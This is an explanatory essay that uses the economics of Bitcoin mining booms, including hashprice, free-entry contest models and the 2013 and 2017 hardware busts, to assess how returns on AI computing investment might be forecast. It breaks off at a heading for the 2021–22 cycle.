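# What cryptocurrency mining booms show about forecasting returns on AI computing investment

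## How do mining and AI computing earn money, and why compare them?

Cryptocurrency miners run computers that maintain the records of a digital currency, and they receive newly created coins in return. Bitcoin, the first and largest such currency, started in 2009, and mining it has since grown from a hobby into an industry with specialized chips and warehouses that has gone through several cycles of boom and collapse. AI computing companies buy and run the chips that train and operate AI models. Their industry is much larger than mining, and its spending was still rising steeply in late 2026. Investors in both industries buy expensive hardware and rely on several years of future income to pay for it, while their rivals keep buying newer hardware. Mining has the more complete record, because anyone can read Bitcoin's ledger and estimate the computing power behind it. This record is therefore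 a useful source of evidence about how a race to buy computing hardware affects the people who pay for it.

### How a miner earns money

Bitcoin users send payments to a network of computers rather than through a bank. Miners group the payments into batches, called blocks, and add each block to a public ledger, the blockchain. Before adding a block, a miner must solve a puzzle, which *An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018) describes. The miner attaches an arbitrary number to a short summary of the block and runs the result through a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without computing it. If the output is below a certain threshold, the block is valid. If not, the miner changes the number and tries again. No method works better than guessing, so a miner's chance of success depends only on its hash rate, the number of guesses it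 makes per second. Miners measure hash rate in terahashes (TH/s, a trillion guesses per second), petahashes (PH/s, 1,000 TH/s) or exahashes (EH/s, 1,000 PH/s).

The first miner to find a valid block receives the whole reward, which is a set number of new coins plus the fees that users attach to their payments. The number of new coins began at 50 per block and halves every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. It has been 3.125 since April 2024, and CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) puts the next halving in April 2028. Fees currently add almost nothing. Over the 144 blocks (about a day's worth) up to 30 November 2026, miners earned 453.25 bitcoin, including only 3.25 from fees.

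A machine mining alone would almost never win. In July 2017, by Prat and Walter's figures, the best machine on sale ran at 14 TH/s on a network of about 10 million TH/s, so it would find one block every thirteen and a half years on average. Miners therefore join pools, which combine their members' hash rate and split the rewards in proportion to each member's contribution. This makes a machine's daily income fairly steady, at least when measured in bitcoin.

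The difficulty adjustment keeps blocks arriving every ten minutes on average, however many machines take part. Every 2,016 blocks, which is about two weeks, the Bitcoin software moves the threshold to make the puzzle harder or easier. If the network's hash rate doubles overnight, blocks arrive every five minutes, and the next 2,016 take one week instead of two. During that week the older machines earn as much as before. Then the puzzle becomes twice as hard, blocks go back to ten minutes, and each older machine earns half what it used to.

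The puzzle also gets easier when miners switch machines off, so the remaining miners each earn more coins. Difficulty reached a record in October 2025, fell by about 20 per cent to a low in June 2026 and recovered most of the loss by October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

Miners sum all this up in one number, the hashprice: the expected daily revenue from one unit of hash rate, before any costs. CoinLab gives the formula as

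hashprice = (new coins + fees per block) × blocks per day × bitcoin price ÷ network hash rate

On 30 November 2026, with bitcoin at $58,918, a day's mining rewards were worth about $26.7 million. Miners were running roughly 1.04 million PH/s of computing power, so the hashprice, or daily revenue per PH/s, was about $25.70, around half its June 2024 level.

Each term in the formula can change the result, and a miner can't control halvings or the bitcoin price. *Hashrate Index Roundup (April 29, 2024)* (Harper, 2024) reports that hashprice was 50 per cent lower after the April 2024 halving than just before it. *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (Harper, Dorey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hashprice rose by 24 per cent in August 2026, while the bitcoin price rose by 25 per cent.

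Mining revenue also exceeds profit by an amount that depends on the machine's age. Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, compares two models from Bitmain, a maker of mining hardware. The newer S21 XP runs at 270 TH/s and draws 3,645 watts; the older S19K Pro runs at 120 TH/s and draws 2,760 watts. At CoinLab's hashprice and an electricity price of five cents per kilowatt-hour, the newer machine earns $6.94 a day and uses $4.37 of electricity. The older one earns $3.08 and uses $3.31, so its owner would do better to switch it off. The older machine may still work perfectly, but the fall in hashprice, to which newer and more efficient machines have contributed, has made it unprofitable at that electricity price.

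Mining hardware changed quickly from the start. Early miners used home computers. In mid-2010 they found that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that draw images in video games, were much more efficient, and a year later some moved to chips that a user can rewire for a particular task. Since 2013 they have mostly used ASICs, chips built for a single task. Prat and Walter point out that this made mining hardware a riskier investment. A miner who quit could sell a GPU to someone who played games, but a Bitcoin ASIC is useful only to other miners, and mining becomes unprofitable for all of them at the same time.

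### Who buys AI computing, and who pays to use it

AI still runs mostly on descendants of those graphics processors. Chips built for AI are called AI accelerators, and Nvidia is the largest seller. They do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, a developer creates a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference means running the model, which happens each time someone sends it a request. The developer pays for training up front and earns income later, when people use the model. *Depreciation* (2025), a post by the engineer David Rosenthal on DSHR's Blog, quotes James O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart, who reported an estimate that 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing power goes into inference. That figure covers AI as a whole, and a company racing to build the next model may well divide its computing very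 differently.

Most of the money for accelerators comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They build data centres on their own balance sheets, use part of the capacity for their own products, and in most cases rent out the rest. Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, are newer companies that rent out accelerators and usually borrow heavily to buy them. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable models. They have mostly rented computing from the other two groups but increasingly commission their own data centres. Alphabet and Meta also train their own models, so the categories overlap. The final customers are people and businesses, who pay for chatbot subscriptions or by the amount of text a model reads and writes.

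Other companies can come between the builder of a data centre and the company that uses it. In December 2024, the trade magazine DCD described the plans for one site in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a company that began by mining cryptocurrency with waste gas from oil wells, would build it with the asset manager Blue Owl Capital. Oracle would lease the site and rent the computing to Microsoft, and OpenAI would use it. The site later became the centrepiece of Stargate, OpenAI's own $500 billion data-centre programme. Under either arrangement, the money to pay for the building must ultimately come from OpenAI's customers or investors.

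The network pays for every valid block on the same terms, so a miner never has to find a customer. The owner of an AI accelerator does, and the hourly rental price that customer pays is AI's closest equivalent to a hashprice. Rental prices are much less uniform, though. Rosenthal's post cites data from 2025 in which smaller suppliers were cutting their prices while the big clouds had hardly changed theirs.

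### How much the largest companies are spending

Capital spending is money a company puts into long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects the plans that five companies gave investors in late October 2026, along with the companies' free cash flow. Free cash flow is the cash left from running the business after capital spending.

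| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $220 billion | negative |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion | negative |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | up to $145 billion | negative |
| SpaceX (which includes xAI) | up to $88 billion | negative |

The five add up to as much as $828 billion, and the first four to $740 billion. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), so the latest plans imply growth of about 80 per cent in a year. These totals cover each company's entire capital spending, so the AI share is smaller. Amazon's total, for example, includes warehouses as well as data centres.

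Commitments for later years are larger still. By the end of October, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. Alphabet alone accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that have not yet begun, some of which run for 30 years. The rest is orders for equipment, energy and other things, a few of them unrelated to data centres. The total should not be compared with a single year's spending, because it mixes orders due within months with rents due in the 2050s.

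The effect of AI spending on cash is recent. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 (Kataria, 2026, *Alphabet postQ*). In the same quarter, Meta (2026) reported $31.86 billion of cash from its operations but only $784 million of free cash flow, which turned negative in the third quarter. Both companies' older businesses remain very profitable, so neither company is losing money in the ordinary sense, but they are investing more than the cash those businesses generate in assets whose returns are still uncertain.

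### Return, payback and depreciation

The return on an investment is what it earns beyond its cost, usually given as a percentage per year. The payback period is the time an asset takes to earn back its purchase price. For example, Nvidia's B200 accelerator cost around $50,000 at its release in late 2024, and by the autumn of 2025 the cheapest suppliers rented it out for $2.80 an hour, according to figures from the journalist Bryce Elder in Rosenthal's post.

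Suppose a customer rents the chip for every hour of the year, and that power, space and staff cost the owner 80 cents an hour (an invented figure). The owner keeps $2.00 an hour, or $17,520 a year, and the payback period is a little under three years. If the chip earns at that rate for four years and is then worth nothing, the return is about 15 per cent a year.

If the rental price falls by 21 per cent in the second year, to $2.20, and the owner's costs stay the same, the margin falls by 30 per cent, to $1.40. If the margin falls by another 30 per cent in each of the next two years, the chip earns about $44,400 over its life, which is less than it cost to buy. The investment goes from a respectable return to a loss, even though the chip works perfectly and is never idle.

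Economic depreciation is the actual loss of an asset's earning value over time. In the second case, the chip's remaining income falls from $44,400 to about $26,900 over the first year, a loss of roughly 40 per cent (ignoring interest). A company that spreads the purchase price evenly over five years would record a loss of only 20 per cent in its accounts, so its reported profit for that year would be too high.

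### Why people compare the two

Rosenthal, who worked at Nvidia in its first years, began comparing mining with AI computing because of how companies depreciate their hardware. He had argued earlier that a mining machine stayed profitable for about 16 months, while mining companies spread its cost over five years. In 2025 he saw the same mismatch at the large AI companies. He attributed both mismatches to new generations of chips doing more work per unit of electricity, which makes older chips too expensive to run before they wear out.

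According to DCD's feature, Bitcoin machines can work anywhere, so miners built wherever they could get cheap electricity quickly, and builders of AI data centres now look for the same thing. Some companies have worked in both industries. CoreWeave mined Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, on GPUs until 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining. Core Scientific, which housed CoreWeave's mining machines then, now houses its AI hardware. By August 2026 the miner Hut 8 had AI contracts worth $26.6 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026). Adam Sullivan, Core Scientific's chief executive, told DCD to expect "much more commoditized compute, similar to what we saw in Bitcoin mining".

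These moves show that miners own something AI companies want, chiefly a connection to the power grid. The buildings are less useful. One data-centre manager told DCD that a 55-megawatt mining site would yield half that capacity or less after conversion to AI. The moves are weaker evidence that the two businesses earn similarly, since a miner who gives up mining for AI presumably expects AI to pay better.

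The main doubt about the comparison concerns where the money comes from. Bitcoin's software issues new coins on a fixed public schedule, currently about 450 a day, however many machines are running. The dollar value of those coins can change enormously (one bitcoin cost about $17,000 in November 2022 and nearly $100,000 two years later), but extra mining doesn't raise it. An additional miner therefore takes income from the others, which allowed Prat and Walter to build their model of the industry on the assumption that newcomers keep arriving until a new machine earns no excess profit. AI computing is sold to customers, and more of it can serve more people, make better models possible and, by lowering prices, bring in uses that nobody would have paid for before. Total revenue can then grow along with the number of chips, and how fast it grows depends on how strongly customers respond to lower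 prices and better models.

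## Why does each new mining machine lower what the others earn?

The hashprice formula comes down to a short equation, which is central to Prat and Walter's model:

P = R ÷ Q

R is the reward pool, the dollar value of the new coins and fees that miners earn each day. Adding machines doesn't increase it. Q is the network's total hash rate, and P is the hashprice. If miners earn $30 million a day and run 600,000 PH/s, each PH/s brings in $50 a day. If they double the hash rate to 1.2 million PH/s and the bitcoin price stays the same, each PH/s brings in $25 a day.

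Every purchase has the same effect on a small scale. Suppose a newcomer adds 6,000 PH/s to the original 600,000, an increase of 1 per cent. Revenue per PH/s falls to about $49.50. The newcomer collects roughly $297,000 a day, and the other miners together lose the same amount.

Real figures fit the equation closely. At the end of 2021, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor End of Year Report* (2022), miners were running 170.87 EH/s and earning 530 satoshis (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) per TH/s per day. That comes to about 906 bitcoin a day, of which the software issued 900 and fees supplied the rest. Over that year the hash rate rose by 17 per cent and revenue per TH/s fell by 27 per cent in bitcoin. In dollars, revenue per TH/s rose by 18 per cent because each coin was worth about 60 per cent more, so a miner who looked only at the dollar figure could easily have missed the fall.

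Miners face a demand curve with a price elasticity of exactly one. If they supply 1 per cent more hash rate, the revenue from each unit falls by about 1 per cent and the total stays the same. Prat and Walter point out that this curve is unusual. Most demand curves depend on what customers want, which sellers have to guess, but this one is part of Bitcoin's published rules. Anyone buying a machine could therefore calculate how a given amount of new hash rate would affect its income, but couldn't know how much was coming.

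Earnings per machine sometimes fell steeply. *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014) reports that the hash rate had grown a thousandfold in twelve months, or about ten doublings, and that the income from an existing machine had halved nearly every month. Better machines and a rush of new buyers both contributed, though the paper had no precise data to separate their effects.

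### How much do rivals spend on a fixed prize?

Miners as a group would keep more money if they all bought fewer machines, but each miner can gain by buying more. Economists study this as a contest. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, set up the basic case, in which n miners with equal costs compete for a fixed prize and each is rewarded in proportion to its investment. All the miners then invest the same amount, and a few lines of algebra give the total.

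Let R be the prize, s one miner's spending and S everybody's spending together. The miner expects to win a share s/S of the prize, so

expected profit = R × s/S − s

The miner goes on spending until another dollar brings in only one more dollar. That dollar earns the average return, R/S, minus whatever it takes away from the miner's own machines, which make up a share s/S of the network. The miner therefore stops when

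(R/S) × (1 − s/S) = 1

With n equal miners, s/S is 1/n, and the total comes to

S = R × (n − 1)/n

For a prize of $30 million a day, the formula gives these amounts:

| Equal rivals | Total spending | Share of the prize spent | Profit per rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | $15 million | 50% | $7.5 million |
| 10 | $27 million | 90% | $300,000 |
| 100 | $29.7 million | 99% | $3,000 |

A miner who owns half the network has a reason to add fewer machines, because half of what a new machine earns is lost by the miner's existing machines, whereas a miner who owns a hundredth of the network takes almost all of it from other miners. In *Bitcoin mining as a contest*, Dimitri (2017) likewise found that when there are two miners, both expect a profit, even if their costs differ.

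Economists call it rent dissipation when contestants' spending uses up the value of the prize. Hartley (2001) proved, under fairly broad conditions, that total spending approaches the value of the prize in large contests even if the contestants differ. Miners with unusually low costs can still make a profit, and Arnosti and Weinberg showed that mining becomes much more concentrated when costs are not assumed to be equal.

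In *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (2016), simulated miners did best as a group when they put an average of 15 per cent of their wealth into new hardware. When they all spent more, the network's hash rate rose, nobody got the expected advantage, and hardware and electricity bills grew. Individual miners who were willing to invest more than the rest did no better either, as the correlation between willingness to invest and success was −0.14, close to zero.

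### What does free entry change?

In the table, ten rivals each keep $300,000 a day, which gives an eleventh a good reason to join. Free entry means that nobody can stop it. According to Prat and Walter, a new miner only has to order a machine and download the software.

*Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* (Ma, Gans and Tourky, 2018) models this process with N identical miners who choose how much computing power to buy and then race to solve the puzzle for a prize R. Each miner has a 1/N chance of winning, so each expects to receive R/N. New miners enter until that amount falls to the cost of taking part, at which point the miners' combined cost equals R. Cost here includes an ordinary return on the money invested, so miners still earn that return but no excess profit.

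Ma and colleagues found that the difficulty adjustment, which makes the puzzle harder whenever miners add machines, doesn't restrain this spending. Difficulty determines how long a block takes, while the prize and free entry determine how much miners spend. In their example, if Bitcoin's designers had chosen a target of five minutes per block instead of ten and kept the same reward for each block, the puzzle would be easier, but miners would compete for twice as much money per hour and use twice the resources.

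At the other extreme, a single miner protected from competition would receive every reward regardless of effort. Ma and colleagues calculate that this miner could run the whole network on a laptop, whereas competing miners spend billions of dollars a year. With a small, fixed number of miners, spending falls between these extremes and the miners keep some profit. In the model, a miner wins by completing a set number of computations, so work accumulates, whereas each guess at Bitcoin's puzzle is independent of earlier ones. The free-entry result still holds, because identical miners have equal chances in either version.

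The prize pays for machines as well as electricity, as Digitopoly's *Ending the Bitcoin energy drain* (2017) points out. This spending also helps protect Bitcoin from attack. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* starts from the same zero-profit condition and adds that an attacker would have to match the honest miners' computing power, so the network is safe only if it pays miners enough to make an attack too expensive. Miners earn nothing extra for this security, at least while the coin price stays the same.

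### When do miners buy new machines?

The zero-profit condition determines how much miners eventually spend, but a boom depends on when they spend it, which Prat and Walter built their model to explain.

They treat the purchase of a machine as irreversible, since a Bitcoin ASIC has no use outside mining. To keep the mathematics manageable, they also assume that nobody ever switches a machine off. The reward pool R follows geometric Brownian motion, which economists often use for share prices. This means that its percentage changes are random but scatter around a steady trend. Machines get cheaper at a constant rate a, so the money that bought one unit of hash rate at the start buys A(t) = e^(at) units at time t. The electricity cost of each unit falls at the same rate.

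A potential buyer compares the price of a machine with what it is likely to earn after electricity costs, discounted for the delay in receiving the money. If buying looked profitable, more people would buy, the hash rate would rise, and revenue per unit of hash rate would fall until the advantage had gone. The entry threshold, written P̄(t), is the level of revenue per unit at which a buyer just breaks even. Below it, nobody buys, and revenue per unit rises and falls with the reward pool. When revenue per unit reaches the threshold, just enough new buyers enter to stop it rising further.

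*Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) bases its free-entry model on the difference between two costs: miners pay for owning hardware whether or not it runs, but they pay for electricity only while they mine. A newcomer needs enough revenue to cover both, but someone who has already paid for a machine keeps mining as long as revenue covers the electricity. When revenue is between those two levels, miners neither buy machines nor stop mining.

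The threshold also falls over time. Since both machines and electricity cost less per unit of hash rate each year, a newcomer can break even on less revenue:

P̄(t) = P̄₀ ÷ A(t)

Here P̄₀ is the initial threshold. Revenue per unit therefore has a ceiling that falls at the rate of technical progress.

A machine's owner bears the whole loss of revenue if the bitcoin price falls, but if the price rises while revenue is already at the threshold, other people's new machines absorb the gain. In Prat and Walter's model, a more volatile bitcoin price therefore raises the threshold. Volatility worsens the buyer's bad outcomes without improving the good ones, so the machine has to earn more at the outset to be worth buying. Faster technical progress also raises the threshold, because competition will arrive sooner. Faster expected growth in the reward pool lowers the threshold.

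The whole model then reduces to one rule for the hash rate:

Q(t) = max( Q(t − 1), R(t) × A(t) ÷ P̄₀ )

Q(t) is today's hash rate and Q(t − 1) is yesterday's. R(t) is today's reward pool, and A(t) is how much hash rate a given sum of money buys today, compared with the start. The second expression in the brackets is the hash rate at which revenue per unit would equal today's threshold. If yesterday's hash rate was below that level, miners buy enough machines to reach it. Otherwise they buy nothing, and the hash rate stays the same.

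The earlier network earned $30 million a day with 600,000 PH/s, or $50 per PH/s. If $50 is the threshold and a is 0.76 a year, A will be about 2.14 after a year. Miners will have raised the hash rate to 1.28 million PH/s if the bitcoin price hasn't changed, or to 2.57 million PH/s if the reward pool has doubled to $60 million. In both cases, daily revenue per PH/s will be $23.40. A machine bought at the start would therefore lose more than half its daily income even if its buyer had correctly predicted that bitcoin would double.

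Suppose instead that the reward pool drops to $12 million immediately and stays there. The second expression reaches only 513,000 PH/s by the end of the year, so nobody buys new machines. The hash rate stays at 600,000 PH/s, and each PH/s earns $20.

### How well did the rule predict the hash rate?

Prat and Walter tested the rule on two periods: April 2011 to January 2013, when most miners used GPUs, and October 2014 to March 2017, when they mostly used ASICs. For each period, they chose the values of a and P̄₀ that brought the simulated hash rate closest to the real one. They ran the simulation from the first day's hash rate to the end of the period, using the actual reward pool and making no further corrections. The simulation followed the long-run path of the hash rate closely, with only two adjustable numbers for 608 daily observations in the first period and 913 in the second.

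The estimated rate of progress, continuously compounded, was 1.18 a year in the GPU period and 0.76 in the ASIC period. The cost of a unit of hash rate therefore fell by a factor of about 3.3 a year in the first period and about 2.1 in the second. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, as in one version of Moore's law, the rate is only 0.35. Miners got much faster progress by designing chips around a single calculation, although the easy improvements were evidently running out.

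Hardware data support the later estimate. According to *The Cost and Sustainability of Bitcoin*, the price of mining machines fell from $0.65 to $0.037 per gigahash per second (a thousandth of a TH/s) between January 2015 and July 2018, a rate of about 0.82 a year. Their electricity use per unit of hash rate fell more slowly, at about 0.63 a year, so the assumption that both costs fall at the same rate is only roughly right.

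The model's other estimates imply that in October 2014 miners would buy a new machine only if it could earn at least about $5.30 per TH/s per day, or $5,300 per PH/s. At that rate it would have covered its entire cost, including all its future electricity, in about eleven months. Miners needed to recover their money this quickly because they could expect the ceiling on revenue to fall by more than half within a year. In November 2026 a PH/s earned $25.70 a day.

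Prat and Walter tested the rule on data they hadn't used to fit it. They estimated a and P̄₀ from the early part of the ASIC period and predicted the rest. The estimates barely changed, even when the early part was quite short, and the predictions remained accurate. They couldn't run a convincing version of this test on the GPU period, because the hash rate grew only at the beginning and end of that period.

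Extending the ASIC-period threshold about sixteen months beyond the data, to late July 2018, gives about $0.29 per TH/s per day. Miners were earning about $0.35 then, with bitcoin at $8,200 and the hash rate at 42.6 EH/s, so the threshold was roughly a sixth too low. The full rule would have done much worse in December 2017, when bitcoin briefly reached about $19,000. It implied that the hash rate would immediately exceed 70 EH/s, but the network was still far short of that seven months later.

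The model also made errors of that kind in the original test. When the bitcoin price jumped by 30 per cent or more in a day, manufacturers couldn't make and deliver machines fast enough, and revenue per unit rose above the threshold. Prat and Walter observe that it always came down quickly, because the hash rate caught up and not because the bitcoin price fell. The model also fit the data poorly around the July 2016 halving, which it left out even though miners knew about it in advance. Because miners in the model never switch machines off, it couldn't reproduce any fall in the hash rate.

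The gap between the two periods is a more serious problem. Prat and Walter left out February 2013 to September 2014, when miners were switching to ASICs, because progress was then much too fast and uneven to fit a constant rate. Excluding those months is a fair way to test the rule under the conditions it assumes. But the thousandfold rise in the hash rate falls entirely within them, so the model's good record doesn't cover the time when existing machines lost their income fastest.

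Other evidence does suggest that miners respond to the two quantities in the rule. Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues used international trade in mining hardware to track where miners were setting up, and found that surges in mining respond strongly to coin prices and hardware costs. Local conditions such as electricity prices and temperature help determine which countries the machines go to.

In the published version of the model, Prat and Walter (2021) conclude that miners spent a significant share of their rewards on mining equipment and that their seigniorage, the profit from creating new money, was limited. This is the expected result of rent dissipation. Miners passed much of the value of the new coins on to equipment makers.

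### What happens when miners can leave, or can't buy fast enough?

Dai, Kou and colleagues (2021), in *Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption*, gave the original rule a harder test, using data from September 2018 to May 2021, when the hash rate fell sharply several times. They fitted the rule to twenty months of data, used it to predict the next three months, and repeated this for five overlapping windows. As before, their predictions used the actual reward pool.

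The rule did badly, with reported errors that correspond to a typical daily miss of about 40 per cent between May and November 2020 and about 160 per cent over the following six months. The estimated rate of progress ranged from 0.92 a year in the earliest window to zero in the last two. Bitmain's hardware prices suggested a rate of about 0.26 a year over the whole period, which means machines got about 23 per cent cheaper each year.

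Dai and colleagues then allowed miners to retire machines and added "impetuous entry", a steady stream of newcomers who join regardless of current revenue, for example because they have surplus solar or hydroelectric power to use up. With both changes, the model's typical error fell to around 10 per cent for May to November 2020. This is some evidence that the changes improved the model, because extra adjustable numbers almost always improve the fit to past data but don't guarantee better predictions.

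Even the enlarged model predicted far too much hash rate in early 2021, when the bitcoin price soared and miners couldn't get enough machines. It failed again that summer, after the Chinese government cracked down on mining. China's share of the world's hash rate fell from about 46 per cent in April to almost nothing within three months, and during those months the enlarged model was no better than the original.

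*Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining* (Bertucci et al., 2020) models miners who can't expand instantly, because they need new buildings or because chip makers can produce only so much. If the coin price is constant, the hash rate eventually grows at exactly the rate of technical progress, as miners buy just enough new hardware to make up for the obsolescence of the old. If the price changes, the hash rate moves gradually towards a target that keeps moving. This fits the slow response to price jumps better than an immediate wave of purchases would.

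In Bertucci and colleagues' model, the value that a machine generates for its owner falls towards zero as the obstacles to expansion disappear. If they are right, miners earn excess profits because their rivals are still waiting for machines or buildings, and the profits last about as long as the wait. A hardware shortage then benefits people who already have machines, but it is a poor reason to order more, since the new machines will arrive along with everyone else's.

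### What does the model leave out about the coin price?

All of these models take the value of the reward pool as given. Prat and Walter say they don't try to explain the demand for bitcoin, and they use the actual exchange rate even when they test the rule on later data. Their results show that someone who knew the future bitcoin price could often have estimated the long-run hash rate well. Investors have a much harder task because they don't know that price.

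Bitcoin's price may also depend on mining. In Pagnotta's (2020) model, miners' spending makes the network harder to attack, which makes bitcoin more attractive to hold, and the higher price pays for more mining. If this effect is strong, an extra machine slightly raises the total value of mining rewards, so its owner's income doesn't come entirely at other miners' expense.

The larger difficulty in practice is that past trends in the reward pool have been a poor guide to later ones. Prat and Walter estimated a trend of 1.41 a year for the GPU period, or growth of about 310 per cent a year, and 0.19 for the ASIC period, or about 21 per cent a year. Projecting the older trend from October 2014 to March 2017 would have given a reward pool about 21 times too large. The rule for the hash rate would then have given a hash rate about 21 times too high, but its prediction for revenue per machine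 could still have looked reasonable because the entry threshold held it down.

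## What happened in the mining booms and busts?

Bitcoin mining has gone through four big booms since ASICs arrived, with peaks in 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. After each one, revenue per unit of hash rate fell by at least 60 per cent within about fourteen months. New machines caused most of the fall in 2014, but the fall in 2026 came entirely from a lower coin price.

Comparing the booms takes a measure of hash rate that works for every year. Nobody can count the machines, so analysts estimate hash rate from how quickly blocks arrive, and the daily estimates jump around because finding a block is partly luck. Difficulty is steadier and converts directly:

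hash rate = difficulty × 2³² ÷ 600

Bitcoin miners' total computing power can be estimated from the mining difficulty. Finding a block takes an average of 2³² guesses (about 4.3 billion) multiplied by the difficulty, and the software aims for one block every 600 seconds. On 27 November 2026 the software set difficulty at 145.09 trillion, which implies 1,038.6 exahashes (quintillion guesses) per second. *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (BTC Mining Markets, 2026) gives the same figure. The estimate reflects the two weeks or so before each adjustment, so it misses more recent changes.

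Luxor, a mining-services company, introduced hashprice in 2019 and extended its series back to 2016, according to Bitcoin News' *Bitcoin Hashprice Falls to Lowest in a Decade*. For earlier years, the coin price, the number of new coins and the hash rate give a good approximation of hashprice that omits only fees.

### 2013–14: the first ASICs

Avalon, a Chinese project that grew into the manufacturer Canaan, delivered the first ASIC miners in January 2013. Each cost $1,299 and ran at about 0.066 TH/s, or roughly $19,700 per TH/s. The network then ran at about 21 TH/s, so one machine earned around 11 bitcoin a day. That was worth a little over $200, enough to recover the purchase price within a week.

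Bitcoin cost about $13 at the start of that year and about $1,130 at the end of November, an 84-fold rise. Over the same months miners raised the hash rate about 240-fold, to 5.1 PH/s. Hashprice therefore fell by roughly 65 per cent, from about $2.3 million per PH/s per day to $800,000, during the best year bitcoin has ever had. (Nobody owned a petahash at the start of 2013. The entire network was a fiftieth of one.)

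Most buyers paid in full, months ahead, for machines that didn't exist yet. Butterfly Labs, a company in Kansas, began taking orders in June 2012, and the US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that more than 20,000 customers were still waiting in September 2013. HashFast, in California, offered a 0.4 TH/s machine for $5,600 in August 2013 and promised it for late October. At the end of October, the machine would have earned about half a bitcoin a day. HashFast missed the date, and by late January 2014 the machine would have earned about 0.09 bitcoin a day, or 82 per cent less. The bitcoin price roughly quadrupled between those dates, which offset most of the fall in earnings when measured in dollars.

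The price then fell. Mt. Gox, the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed in February 2014, and by the end of the year a bitcoin cost about $320. Miners still kept adding machines, because manufacturers had orders to fill and each new chip was much better than the one before. In December 2014, a year after the price peak, difficulty fell for the first time in almost two years. The hash rate was then about 291 PH/s, 57 times its level at the price peak, and hashprice had dropped to around $4,000. By January 2015 a new machine cost about $650 per TH/s, 97 per cent less than the first Avalon.

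The companies that failed were mainly manufacturers. HashFast's creditors forced it into bankruptcy in May 2014, during a dispute over whether it owed customers dollars or the bitcoin they had paid. The Federal Trade Commission sued Butterfly Labs that September, and a court temporarily shut it down. CoinTerra, in Texas, filed for liquidation in January 2015. KnCMiner of Sweden, which had delivered its early machines roughly on time, lasted until May 2016.

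### 2017–18: Bitmain's write-downs and Nvidia's unsold cards

In 2017, a shortage of mining hardware limited how fast the hash rate could grow. Bitcoin rose from about $1,000 in January to $19,100 in mid-December, while the hash rate rose only fivefold, from 2.3 to 11.4 EH/s. Hashprice therefore rose from about $790 to $3,000 per PH/s per day, excluding transaction fees, which were unusually high that December. This shortage made Prat and Walter's rule overshoot.

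Bitmain, a Beijing company whose Antminer machines made up about three-quarters of the market by revenue, gained most from the boom. Its sales grew from about $280 million in 2016 to $2.5 billion in 2017, and were $2.8 billion in the first half of 2018 alone, according to the prospectus it filed in Hong Kong that September. It earned a profit of about $700 million in 2017 and about the same in the first half of 2018.

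The machines ordered at the price peak came online in 2018. By early October the hash rate was 53 EH/s, nearly five times its level at the peak, and bitcoin had fallen to about $6,500. Hashprice had already fallen by 93 per cent, to around $220. Bitcoin dropped again in November, reaching about $3,250 by mid-December, and this time many miners switched off their machines. Three adjustments in a row cut difficulty by a total of about 29 per cent. Mao Shixing, founder of the mining pool F2Pool, estimated that miners had turned off 600,000 to 800,000 machines since the middle of November.

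Bitmain had to commit to chips months before it could sell the finished machines, so it was holding stock when demand collapsed. It wrote down its inventory by about $390 million in the first half of 2018, while still reporting record profits, and reportedly lost around $500 million in the third quarter. It laid off staff that winter and let its share offering lapse in March 2019. In July 2018, buyers were paying about $37 per TH/s, or roughly $520 for the most common type of machine. The Japanese company GMO Internet took a loss of 35.5 billion yen (about $320 million) on its mining business and stopped making machines. Giga Watt, which housed other people's machines in Washington State, filed for bankruptcy in November 2018.

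Nvidia got into trouble through Ethereum, which people mined on ordinary graphics cards. Ethereum's coin rose from about $8 at the start of 2017 to $1,400 a year later, then fell to about $85 by December 2018. Nvidia reported $289 million of sales specifically to miners in the quarter that ended in April 2018. It forecast $100 million for the next quarter but sold $18 million.

Nvidia could see only part of the demand from miners, because they also bought gaming cards from the same shops as gamers, and Nvidia counted those sales as gaming revenue. When the miners stopped buying, distributors and shops had months of unsold mid-range cards. In November 2018 Nvidia took a $57 million inventory charge and held back further shipments of those cards, and its shares fell by 19 per cent in a day. Its gaming revenue dropped from $1.76 billion in the August–October quarter to $954 million in the next.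 In 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle a charge by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had failed to tell investors how much of its earlier growth in gaming came from mining.

The inventory charge was small for a company of Nvidia's size. The forecasting error was more serious because temporary customers had been buying the same product as permanent ones, and Nvidia's sales figures didn't separate the two groups.

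### 2021–22: record machine prices, then bankruptcy

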